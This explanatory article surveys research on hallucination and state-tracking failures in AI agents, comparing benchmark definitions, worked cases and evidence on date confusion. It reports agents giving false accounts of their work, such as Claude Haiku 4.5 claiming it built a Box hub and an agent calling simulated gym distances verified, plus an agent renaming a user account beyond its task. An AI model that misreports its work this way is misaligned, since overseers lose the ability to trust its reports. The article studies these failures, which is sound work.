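# Hallucination and state-tracking failures in long agent interactions

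## What does it mean for an agent to lose track of its own record?

An AI agent hallucinates or loses track of state when it asserts or acts on something that its own instructions and data contradict or never contained. For example, it may search last year's orders even though its instructions include today's date. It may look up a customer under an email address that nobody supplied, or report ticket priorities that differ from the ones it just retrieved. Researchers call this a lack of groundedness.

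*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. The word later came to cover fluent statements that are false. Its meaning widened again with agents, because an agent can make mistakes in what it does as well as in what it writes.

### How an agent works

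An agent consists of a language model and a program around it, the harness. The model only turns text into more text, and the harness does everything else. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software. If it produces a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop runs until the model writes a final message. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The result of a call is an observation, and the full sequence of reasoning, calls, observations and answers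 is the agent's trajectory.

A tool call names a tool and fills in its parameters. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that searches a shop's customers by name, email address or loyalty tier. The tool's definition allows only three loyalty tiers (standard, gold and platinum) but accepts any string as an email address. The software can therefore reject a made-up tier immediately, but it accepts a made-up address and the search finds no one.

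In Codex, the model keeps nothing between calls, so it rereads the history of the run each time. Apart from that text, it has only what it learned in training, and its training data end at a date called the training cutoff. The model cannot get today's date from its training, so the harness, the user or a tool has to supply it. The context window limits how much text the model can read and write in one call. When a Codex run grows past a set threshold, the harness replaces the history with a shorter stand-in, a step that Bolin calls compaction.

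Even without compaction, the agent has to read its record carefully. If Codex's working folder changes during a run, the harness appends a message naming the new folder. It leaves the earlier message unchanged because that makes the next call cheaper. The prompt then names two working folders, and only the later one is right. State tracking means keeping a correct account of what is true now, given everything that has happened since the run began.

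### The environment, the record and the agent's output

An agent rarely sees the whole of the system it works on. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) models this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model from decision theory. Each observation the agent receives reveals only part of the environment's true state. From these observations the agent builds a belief state, a running picture of the world that guides its next action. Nobody can read the belief state directly, but an outsider can inspect the text that went into the model and what came out.

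Three things can disagree: the actual state of the environment, the agent's record of it, and what the agent says or does. The record consists of the instructions, the user's messages and the observations. The agent's remarks sit in the same context window, but they are claims to check against the record. An agent that treats its own earlier guess as an observation has already stopped distinguishing its claims from the record.

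An agent's record can fail to match the environment even when the agent invents nothing. In one of Ritchie and colleagues' tasks, a customer asked about two graphics cards from "Vortex Labs". The shop's database spelled the brand "VortexLabs", without the space, so a search by brand returned nothing, and three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max) reported that the shop did not carry the cards. Their answer was false but consistent with their search results, and their mistake was to give up after trying one spelling.

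Liu and colleagues give an example in which the agent's record is accurate but its action doesn't match it. A user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The page's code, which the agent can read, contains one button for confirming the payment and one for cancelling it. The agent tries to click a submit button that does not exist.

Groundedness is agreement between the record and what the agent asserts or passes to a tool. An agent that accurately reports an out-of-date database entry is grounded even though its answer is false, while an agent that correctly guesses a customer's email address is not grounded. Groundedness is narrower than truth and easier to check, because the record is available and the state of the world often isn't.

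Published definitions of hallucination differ slightly. Liu and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a reference source. The evaluator must name that source in advance, along with a rule for settling conflicts between sources. A claim that nobody can settle is labeled "unknown" rather than a hallucination, so their definition could miss an invented detail. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for agent hallucination, uses a definition closer to the idea of a record. It tests for actions that are unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or what the agent currently observes. It also separates hallucinated actions from other wrong ones, since an agent can read everything in front of it correctly and still plan badly, and a separate test is needed to distinguish the two.

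An agent's harness may carry out an ungrounded sentence that a person reading it in a chat might have doubted. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to message several employees of a simulated company about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open the chat with Mark Johnson, but its click was malformed. Although the screen still showed Mike's chat, the agent went ahead as though the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

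An ungrounded step can also cause errors later, because the harness adds each call and its result to the prompt and the next steps build on them. Lin and colleagues treat agent hallucinations separately from errors in text because they propagate through longer chains and because real actions have more serious consequences. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, follow one such chain through a published log. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It opened the user administration page and renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Two observations during the run contained evidence that something was wrong, but the agent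 acted on neither. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and the account still had the wrong name.

### The Surge AI study

In January 2026, Ritchie and colleagues at the data company Surge AI published a study that included groundedness among the abilities an agent must have. The study uses CoreCraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts, with databases of customers, employees, products, orders and support tickets. The agent plays a customer-support worker. People with experience of that job wrote the 150 tasks, which range from a single lookup, such as counting the refunds in July 2025, to working out why a customer's processor, motherboard and memory are incompatible and finding the cheapest fix.

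The researchers ran nine models in November 2025 and added new releases in December. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro from Google, Nova 2 Pro and Nova 1 Pro from Amazon, Kimi K2 Turbo from Moonshot AI, Qwen3-Max from Alibaba, and Mistral Medium 3.1. Every model received the same system prompt (the standing instructions) and could make any number of tool calls before answering. Another language model then graded the outcome against detailed human-written criteria.

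GPT-5.2 did best and completed 61% of the tasks, so even the strongest agent failed about 40%. GPT-5 completed 57%, Gemini 3 Pro 40% and Nova 2 Pro 27%. (The paper's text puts Gemini 3 Pro third, behind Claude Opus 4.5, which can only be right if one leaves GPT-5 out.)

Ritchie and colleagues then sorted the failed runs by type of failure and arranged the types in a five-level hierarchy.

| Level | What it requires | A failure from the study |
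|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Calling tools with suitable values and using what they return | GPT-4o entered "high" as a ticket's status, although the tool had a separate field for priority |
| 2. Planning and goal formation | Breaking a task into steps and carrying them out | Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium entered a product's name where the order search needed a product ID, without looking up the ID first |
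| 3. Adaptability | Changing approach when a result is unexpected | Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the empty search for "Vortex Labs" |
| 4. Groundedness | Staying with the current context, without inventing information or losing track of state | Kimi K2 Turbo searched the wrong year |
| 5. Common-sense reasoning | Drawing inferences that the instructions leave unsaid | GPT-5 did not recognise a refund request as a return, although the customer mentioned that the package had arrived |

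By their account, the weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels and the stronger ones at the last two. They don't claim that models master the levels in strict order, since the abilities overlap and the best models still occasionally get a simple tool call wrong. In an earlier write-up of the first nine models, Surge AI rated Kimi K2 Turbo above Qwen3-Max and the Gemini models of the time at planning and adapting, but found that it had major trouble staying grounded. Surge AI also named groundedness as a major factor separating Claude Sonnet 4.5 from GPT-5. If that reading is right, an agent can plan a task well and still stray from the facts while carrying it out.

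### Three groundedness failures

Kimi K2 Turbo's task was to find orders from 25 to 31 August 2025, and the first line of its system prompt read "The current date is September 15, 2025." Kimi searched the same dates in 2024, then gave the year as 2025 in its final response. The task includes the year in the paper, but only the days and month in Surge AI's earlier write-up. On the paper's version, the search contradicted both the user's request and the system prompt; on Surge AI's, Kimi had to work out the year from the system prompt. The error in the answer is arguably worse than the one in the search, because a search for 2024 is valid and would not have triggered an error message, and the label "2025" then hid the mistake from anyone who read only the answer. Surge AI adds that Kimi "frequently" got the year wrong in tool calls, but gives no count.

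In the case of the email address, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find details of customers who had ordered before 30 September and whose orders had not yet shipped. It correctly found one of the orders, but then searched for the customer under an email address it had made up. When the search failed, Claude tried other search terms and recovered. Ritchie and colleagues take this as evidence that adaptability can partly make up for poor grounding, though this works only when the invented value produces a visible failure, as it did in this lookup. If the tool had sent an email instead, the made-up address might have belonged to somebody. The classification is also debatable, because the same paper lists knowing that email addresses can follow predictable patterns under common sense. Trying a likely address might be reasonable for a worker who knows that it is a guess.

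Claude's other lapse came in its final answer, after it had searched correctly. Asked to find support tickets and report their priority, it queried for tickets of "normal" priority. Its answer listed two of the returned tickets as "high priority", although both were clearly marked "normal". It then listed them again in the section for normal tickets, with a remark that they were already listed as high priority. The answer contradicted both the retrieved data and itself. No later tool call followed that might have failed and prompted Claude to recheck, so the error reached the user.

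Surge AI's follow-up of February 2026 describes a case from the same shop with a clearer consequence. A customer's new computer had a faulty cooling system. The shop accepted returns within 21 days of delivery, and the date in the task was 1 December. The order details showed that the package had arrived but not when. Gemini 3 Flash gave the delivery date as 5 November, apparently reading it out of the shipment's ID, "ship-251105-676", and drafted an email telling the customer that the return window had closed. GPT-5.2 looked up the shipment to find the missing date, which was 13 November, so the customer could still return the computer. The digits Gemini used were in the record, but nothing there identified them as a delivery date. Surge AI comments that outright hallucinations are declining while unjustified assumptions of this sort remain.

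### Limits of the study

The three cases are illustrations. Ritchie and colleagues leave counting the failures at each level to future work, so their paper doesn't show what share of GPT-5.2's or any other model's failures came from poor grounding. The levels can also overlap. Kimi's wrong year is a tool call with an unsuitable value, which would fit the first level as well as the fourth. And because the grading depended on the final answer or the completed action, an agent could invent a value, recover and still pass, and the failure rate would not include that lapse.

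The headline score depends heavily on the tasks and the marking. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on a newer set of tasks in the same shop and passed a run only if it met every criterion. GPT-5.2 passed 29.7%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 30.8%. Newer models have since scored far higher. On Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page in late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the CoreCraft ranking with 80.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Neon at 77.4% each. These scores are not directly comparable with the January study's, which came from a different set of tasks, and they don't show how many of the remaining failures are failures of grounding. But Kimi K2 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are models from 2025, and their lapses shouldn't be read as a description of current models.

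The cases also don't show that long runs caused the errors. The study's definition of groundedness mentions losing track of state "across extended interactions", yet Kimi missed a date on the first line of its instructions during what looks like a simple order search, and Claude mislabelled tickets it had just retrieved. Ritchie and colleagues do not report how many steps or how much text preceded any of the three errors, and they did not vary the length of the context. Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. They set no minimum number of steps, so a run of only a few might qualify. Testing whether length itself makes agents lose their grounding would require varying the length while holding the task fixed.

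## How is a groundedness failure told apart from a reasoning error?

An agent can answer wrongly because it had the wrong facts or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones, and the answer alone doesn't show which. A reviewer can tell by comparing the agent's step with the record it had at the time. Ritchie and colleagues put these failures on separate levels of their hierarchy. The fixes differ, since an agent that overlooked a date may only need to see it again, while one that saw the date and miscounted the days needs to reason better.

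### A test for a wrong step

Wang and colleagues wrote a decision tree to tell these failures apart when they studied 95 failed runs. They used instances of Anthropic's model Claude as annotators, and a pilot had shown that the annotators disagreed about the labels without fixed rules. The tree labels the event that started each failure. *Fabrication* means the agent asserted a fact or result it had not observed, or passed a placeholder to a tool as a real value. *Integration* means the agent misread or dropped an observation that was in its input, and *decision* means it had adequate information but still chose wrongly. Other labels cover faults in tools, outside systems, handoffs between agents and the task description itself.

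The labels for the agent's own reading and reasoning can be turned into a test:

1. Look in the text the model received for the value it needed, or for anything from which that value follows. If the record offers neither and the agent supplied a value anyway, the agent fabricated it.
2. If the record does supply the value, compare it with the one the agent used. If they differ, the agent misread or dropped an observation.
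3. If every value matches the record and the conclusion is still wrong, the agent made a reasoning error.

Fabrications and dropped observations are both groundedness failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated an email address. It also mislabelled support tickets because it misread their priorities, which were correct in the search results. If it had copied the priorities correctly and then miscounted the tickets, it would have made a reasoning error.

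The record here means the text the model received at that step, which may be less than the full log an investigator reads afterwards. It excludes observations that arrived later and those the harness had already cut to save space. Zhang and colleagues list the loss of earlier history from a limited context window as one cause of wrong actions that are not hallucinations.

A calculated value can be missing from the record without being made up. If an agent adds up five prices that match the record and gets the total wrong, it has made a reasoning error, because only the arithmetic failed.

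The boundary between fabrication and misreading is less clear than it looks in the tree, because a misread value, like a fabricated one, is usually missing from the record. For example, Kimi K2 Turbo searched the wrong year, 2024. That year doesn't appear in the published prompt, so an annotator who checked for fabrication first might choose that label. But the prompt did include the right year, so "dropped an observation" describes the mistake better.

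*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a set of tests in which agents operate copies of office software, contains a harder case. Gemini 3 Flash opened a direct-message channel in Slack, a workplace chat service, and received the channel's ID. Two steps later it used an ID it had made up and received an error that no such channel existed. Pysklo and colleagues count this as a hallucination, but under the test above it is a dropped observation, because the correct ID was available to copy. Both descriptions are accurate and worth recording, since a search for unsourced values would catch the made-up ID and a reminder of the real one might have prevented the mistake.

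### Restating the fact and running the agent again

A log shows what the model received but not which parts the model used. An experiment can help tell the two failures apart. The tester copies the run up to just before the wrong decision, adds the correct fact in a plain sentence, and lets the agent continue. If the error disappears, the agent could reason from the fact once it was stated plainly, so the original failure was probably one of grounding. If the error persists, faulty reasoning is the better explanation.

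Zhang and colleagues built most of what such an experiment needs. They save a snapshot of everything the model has at a decision point (the instructions, the history of the run and the current observation), then ask a model for its next action. They keep only snapshots that contain enough information for a correct decision. Because the snapshot stays the same across trials, an experimenter could add a single sentence and attribute a consistent change in behaviour to it.

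Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, use a related idea to decide which step of a run is to blame. Let *y(τ)* be the answer that a run *τ* produces and *y\** the correct answer. Let *τ(t)* be the run that results from replacing step *t* with a correct version and letting the agent carry on from there. Step *t* counts as hallucinated if

*y(τ) ≠ y\** and *y(τ(t)) = y\**.

If several steps qualify, the earliest is the responsible one.

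This definition locates an error but doesn't show what kind it is, because correcting a bad inference repairs a run just as well as correcting a wrong date. Restating only the fact can separate the two, because it leaves the inference to the agent. The definition is also hard to apply when a run contains two independent mistakes, since correcting only one may not produce the right answer. In practice, the annotators for *AgentHallu* traced errors back by reading the runs, using the definition as a guide.

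Neither group ran the version that restates a fact, and it would need some precautions. The added sentence should state the fact, such as "The package has arrived", and not the conclusion, such as "This is a return". Models vary from one attempt to the next, so each version needs several runs. Some runs should include an irrelevant reminder, in case any reminder makes the agent more careful. If the error persists, it's also worth asking the agent to repeat the fact, since it may have ignored it again.

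The test works less well for fabrications. Giving an agent the email address it lacked will almost certainly help, but that doesn't show why it invented one. It would be more informative to add "The customer's email address has not been provided" and check whether the agent looks the address up or still invents one.

### Competing definitions

Published benchmarks distinguish hallucination from other errors in different ways. Zhang and colleagues come closest to the test above by asking whether an action is faithful to the agent's context. Their hallucinated actions include calling a made-up function, repeating a completed step and clicking a button that isn't there. They don't count wrong actions that come from flawed planning or unfamiliarity with the software. They also needed a third class, "incomplete", for behaviour that is neither faithful nor clearly hallucinated. For instance, an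 agent with an impossible task might keep looking for a missing field without inventing it or reporting that the task can't be done.

Pysklo and colleagues gave an LLM judge a scheme of 31 error types. The judge's instructions distinguish inventing a state of affairs from forgetting the real one, and guessing without checking from presenting an invented fact as known. These distinctions are useful, but the scheme surprisingly classes forgetting, guessing and confusion about dates as reasoning errors. In the published totals, Pysklo and colleagues also combine invented parameters with badly formatted ones under "parameter errors". Their hallucination rate therefore leaves out many failures that count as ungrounded here, including forgotten state and at least some invented email addresses.

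Liu, Yang and colleagues discard runs that end without a complete answer and call any remaining run hallucinated if its final answer is wrong. Of their 693 runs, 443 are hallucinated. They attribute 118 of these to reasoning, including 45 to mathematical errors. Under this definition, an agent that reads a problem correctly but reaches a wrong answer through an arithmetic mistake has hallucinated. They attribute another 73 runs to false information from a user, which an agent could repeat while staying faithful to its record. The definition also leaves out cases where an agent invents a value but recovers and gives the right answer.

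*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark on Chinese law that evaluates the agent's whole run. It has 27 types of error, some about legal content and others about how the agent worked. A memory failure is forgetting or misremembering something from earlier in the interaction, such as a party's name or the user's original question. Misuse of an observation means the agent misread correct content from a tool, for example by mistaking a 2018 case for one from 2008. Using the wrong tool or parameter has its own label.

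These categories match the causes of groundedness failures well, but Zhou and colleagues also count faulty logic as hallucination. In one of their examples, a law requires intent, the facts show only negligence, and the agent concludes that the requirement is met. The agent may have every fact right, so by the test above this would be a reasoning error.

An agent can make errors during a run and still answer correctly, and a benchmark that checks only the answer would count that run as free of hallucination. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 agent configurations, including some built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the runs that answered objective questions correctly, on average 68% contained at least one error of legal content and 37% contained at least one error of planning, reasoning, memory or tool use.

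The table applies each definition to three runs from Ritchie and colleagues' study. The benchmark authors labelled other runs, so the table shows the labels their definitions imply for these three.

| Definition | Kimi K2 Turbo searches 2024 instead of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 invents an email address, then recovers | GPT-5 fails to recognise a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step test | Dropped observation | Fabrication | Reasoning error, if it took in the whole ticket |
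| Zhang and colleagues | Hallucinated action | Hallucinated action | Wrong action, not a hallucination |
| Pysklo and colleagues | Reasoning error | Invented parameter, or a reasoning error if it was a guess | Reasoning error |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Hallucinated run | No hallucination, if the final answer was right | Hallucinated run |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hallucination (memory or tool call) | Hallucination (tool call) | Hallucination (overlooked fact) |

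Hallucination rates from different benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the benchmarks define hallucination the same way. For example, a model could lower its rate on *AgentHallu* by improving at arithmetic, without becoming any more faithful to its record.

### Hard cases

GPT-5's task was to find support tickets filed under "other" that belonged under "returns". One customer wanted a refund because their son had used their card without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier. This was a return rather than a cancellation because the customer already had the package. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but didn't flag it.

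Ritchie and colleagues treat this as a failure of common sense. Under the test, that is correct if GPT-5 took in the whole message, because it then had every fact and missed only the inference. But GPT-5 could have retrieved the ticket without using every sentence in it. If it passed over the sentence about the package, it dropped an observation. To check, one could add "The customer has received the package" just before GPT-5 sorts the tickets. If GPT-5 then flagged this ticket consistently, and an irrelevant reminder had no such effect, it had probably overlooked the delivery the first time.

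Another of GPT-5's mistakes shows why "misread" needs a narrow meaning. A customer who wanted a new graphics card wrote, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." The customer was explaining how to find the account. GPT-5 had the words right but took them as a request to change the name. This is a reasoning error if "misread" means only getting words or values wrong. If it also included wrong interpretations, almost any misunderstanding of a customer would count as a groundedness failure.

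GPT-4o's mistake with ticket priorities looks like the opposite problem. It entered "high" in the wrong field, but the word came straight from the task, so searching the record for the value would not reveal the error. Catching it requires checking the field as well. Pysklo and colleagues classify this kind of error under misuse of parameters, giving the example of putting a location in a calendar event's summary. Ritchie and colleagues label GPT-4o's mistake as tool use, which seems right because the model neither invented nor lost a fact about the tickets.

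However, a tool-use error can lead to an ungrounded guess. In one *Agent-Diff* run, the model gpt-oss-120b entered "HIGH" as a priority in the project-management tool Linear, which accepts only numbers in that field. The model tried to look up the correct number, got nothing useful back and guessed 3, when the correct number was 2. Entering "HIGH" was a tool-use error because the value was right but in the wrong form, and guessing 3 was a groundedness failure because the model had no source for it.

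Default values are harder to classify because some of them have a source. The customer-search tool in Ritchie and colleagues' shop returns ten results unless the agent asks for a different number. An agent that relies on that limit is grounded, since the tool's definition includes it. Suppose instead that a user asks for a meeting without giving its length, and the agent books an hour, which is a reasonable choice. Pysklo and colleagues would call this an unchecked assumption, and so a reasoning error, but Zhang and colleagues count acting on intentions the user hasn't stated as a hallucination.

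On the three-step test, the hour is ungrounded unless the instructions allow the agent to choose. The agent's wording also matters, because "I've assumed an hour" is true and lets the user correct it, while "You asked for an hour" is a fabrication. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an agent presented a guess as fact. It had asked a colleague for the list of people at a meeting, and the colleague asked which department had organised it. With DeepSeek-chat as its model, the agent replied that it was the Engineering department, although it had no information about this. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it asked the user.

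A stale value was once correct, so a simple search of the record can find support for it. Suppose an agent moves a file and later tries to open it in the old folder. The old location is still in the record, but the result of the move has replaced it, so the test has to use the latest value. Pysklo and colleagues label this mistake a state-tracking error, a category that includes failing to update one's understanding after something changes. If another person had moved the file without the agent's knowledge, the agent would still be grounded.

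Finally, an agent can state the truth in its reasoning but not in its answer. For instance, it may note in its reasoning that a day has passed, then ignore this in its answer. In *Agent-Diff*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub", a shared collection of files in the storage service Box, and add result files to it. Without the documentation, it tried an unrelated feature and got empty responses. It noted that the only collection it could see was called "Favorites", not the one it needed. It still reported in its final message that it had created the hub, added eight files and checked the result.

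Pysklo and colleagues call this a hallucination, but they classify a similar case as a reasoning error. In that case, gpt-oss-120b planned to delete an old calendar, never did so, and reported that every task was complete. The difference may be that gpt-oss-120b never noticed the omission, while Claude had written down evidence against its own report. They also classify reasoning that contradicts the next action as a reasoning error. The simplest approach is to check whether each output is grounded separately. Claude's final report was ungrounded even though its earlier note about "Favorites" was grounded.

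### When a false statement might be a lie

Claude Haiku 4.5's report was false, and something Claude had already written showed that it was. Wang and colleagues found a similar case, in which an agent that had to verify information from other agents noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Neither case is clearly a lie. A lie is usually understood as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead someone. A log that contains the truth in one place and a falsehood in another is not enough to establish that belief or purpose.

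An experimenter could check whether the agent had the truth available by stopping the run just before the final answer and asking a neutral question, such as "Did anyone measure these distances?" If the agent answers "no" every time and still reports the gyms as verified when the run continues, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. The false report would also have to recur across reruns, since a single instance could be a slip.

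It is harder to establish whether a false report serves a purpose. One could vary what the agent stands to gain, for example by telling it in some runs that an honest report of failure is acceptable and in others that only success earns a reward. If the agent makes false reports only when success is required for the reward, that would be evidence of a purpose. If false reports are equally common in both conditions, a habit of ending tasks with a success message would explain them just as well.

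An agent's written reasoning can help distinguish a groundedness failure from a reasoning error, but it isn't conclusive. Zhang and colleagues use it to judge whether an agent's beliefs are faithful to its context, and it is often the best evidence available. However, the model generates this reasoning too, and its answer doesn't necessarily depend on it. Until the cause is known, "fabrication" is the safer word because it describes how a statement relates to the record without implying a motive.

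### How far annotators agree

Even trained people find these distinctions difficult. Liu, Yang and colleagues used ten graduate-level annotators with expertise in AI, who, before any discussion, agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run was hallucinated, 81.9% on the category and 77.9% on the responsible step. The first figure is high largely because they only had to compare the final answer with a known correct one. They agreed most about runs that tested tool use, with 92.2% on the category and 85.4% on the step. Agreement on the category fell to 74.3% for science questions, and agreement on the step fell to 69.2% for general-assistant tasks.

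The annotators checked suggestions written by language models, and seeing the same suggestion could make them agree more, which would raise these numbers. But the researchers had also removed every run on which four LLM judges fully agreed, which lowers the numbers because the remaining runs were unusually hard to label. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, and the published labels are their consensus.

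Zhou and colleagues report higher agreement, with three qualified legal experts agreeing on 95.07% of 1,395 decisions about whether a particular error was present. This task is easier because each decision is a yes or no about a named error, and the experts don't have to choose among several possible causes or find the step where the error began.

The other labels have had less human checking. Pysklo and colleagues took theirs from a single model, Gemini 3 Flash. Wang and colleagues have no human agreement figure for theirs, and say that the kind of fault was among the hardest things to label and that a human check might well change some of the results. They compared the step where each error began with the decisive step that people had marked in the same runs, and the two matched in 40 of 88. That comparison is only a rough guide, because the first label marks where the run went off course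 and the second marks the step whose correction would have saved it. Any count of fabrications against reasoning errors from these two studies therefore depends on a model's judgment about boundaries that trained people also dispute.

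## Why does an agent that knows the date act on a different one?

Temporal confusion occurs when an agent has the right date in its record but acts on another, and it takes at least three forms. The model may fall back on a year from its training data, which could explain why Kimi K2 Turbo searched for 2024. It may treat an old observation as fresh because it ignores the time between messages. Or it may correctly conclude that an appointment is over and still help the user prepare for it.

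### Years learned in training

A language model learns by predicting text, and that text implies a present. Sentences about 2015 mostly use the past tense, sentences about 2040 mostly use the future, and the switch falls around the time people wrote them. A Stanford group, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used this to measure a model's default sense of the present. They gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probability of a past verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The year the model takes as current is the first year *y* for which

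*P(past | y) < P(present or future | y)*.

Across 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

The researchers fine-tuned a small model, OLMo2-1B, to expect the current year in its system prompt, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the current year, the model gave the one in the prompt 94.6% of the time. But its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time, and always implied a present between 2019 and 2030. Some larger models showed the same gap. Qwen3.5-9B repeated the stated year every time but matched its tenses to it in only about 1% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B did best, matching its tenses to the stated year in 53% of cases.

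So a model can repeat a date correctly and still write as though it were another year. Tool calls are predicted text too. When the model fills in the year of a search, one line of instructions gives the right year, but a great deal of training text makes other years more likely. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured verb tenses, not tool calls, so their experiment doesn't show that this competition causes wrong searches. Most of their target years were also far from the present, whereas an agent usually runs only a year or two past its training cutoff. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, OLMo2-1B's tenses did match.

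Learned facts can also override a stated year. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking a model what year the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for as of 2019. The right answer is 2020, but a model may say 2021 because its training data include the postponement.

The closest evidence on search queries comes from law. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite articles of Chinese law as they stood in a given year, using 13 versions from 2000 to 2025. Every model did best on the versions from 2021 and 2022, near its training cutoff, and worse on older and newer ones. Search agents could have looked up the right version, but they rarely put a date in their queries. This matters because a court must judge a 2010 case under the probation rule as amended in 2009, and using the 2023 version can reverse the outcome. But the researchers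 counted queries that mentioned a time, not queries with the wrong year, so their results don't show how common Kimi's mistake is.

### When the model rejects the date

In the best-known case of temporal confusion, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 that the date was 17 November 2025, the day before the model's release. Its training data ended in 2024, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes. Karpathy then realised that the model's search tool was off. After he turned it on, Gemini checked the headlines, accepted the date and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, gives the full account.

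The missing search tool explains part of this. Without it, Gemini had only Karpathy's word and some pasted material, which a prankster could have faked. But other users had the same problem even when the system prompt gave the date. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 to edit an article about recent events. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model's summarised reasoning treated the article as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

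Turning search on didn't always help either. *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a post from February 2026, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning after the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. The model considered whether the system clock was wrong or the user wanted fiction. For another question, it judged its own search results to be "almost certainly simulated". The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after a lot of wasted effort. The pattern predates Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that Gemini 2.5 described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" in an April 2025 conversation.

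These anecdotes cover two generations of one company's models and include no error rate, but they describe a different fault from Kimi's. Kimi gave the year as 2025 in its final answer, and nothing published suggests that it questioned the date. Gemini's reasoning discussed the date at length and rejected it. Repeating the date might help an agent that overlooked it, but an agent that treats the date as fictional may need evidence that it is real.

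Rejecting the date could do more harm in an agent than in a chat, because the agent might discard good observations as fakes. One user's report, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, describes a worse failure, in which a coding agent offered to add references to a website and every link it added was dead. The agent then said it had thought 2026 was in the future, but an explanation given after the fact is weak evidence of why it made up the links.

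A date can also affect work that has nothing to do with dates. The standard prompt format for Meta's Llama models prints the training cutoff, December 2023, directly above today's date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that when today's date was set to one in 1941 or 1963, chosen by an optimisation procedure, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points on a general knowledge test and by 20.8 on an instruction-following test. Without the cutoff line, the drops shrank to 7.3 and 3.1 points. These figures rest on only 96 questions, and no real harness would supply such a date, but they suggest that a model's response to a date depends partly on the text beside it.

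### Time that passes between messages

A date in the prompt describes a single moment. The user may then leave for an hour or a month, and what the agent retrieved before the pause may be out of date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents allow for this. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from stock trading, where facts change within seconds, to university degree requirements, which rarely change. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool to retrieve information that could answer the user's last message. It can answer from that information or call the tool again.

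Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in their timestamps, mainly in the gap before the last message. The gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours in fast-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days and three months in slow-changing ones. At least five people judged each of the 5,592 resulting cases, deciding whether the agent should call the tool. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly preferred one choice.

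They scored each model by its normalised alignment rate:

*NAR = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]*

Where people wanted a new tool call, *TP* counts the times the model made one and *FN* the times it didn't. Where they wanted a direct answer, *TN* counts direct answers and *FP* counts unnecessary calls. The formula averages the success rates for these two groups. A model that always called the tool would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing.

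Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and several versions of Qwen3. Without timestamps, the best scored just over 55%, as expected, since the models couldn't tell how long the pause had been. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models made more calls when given timestamps, both where people wanted them and where they didn't. A model that used the timestamps well would have made more calls only where people wanted them, and fewer where they didn't.

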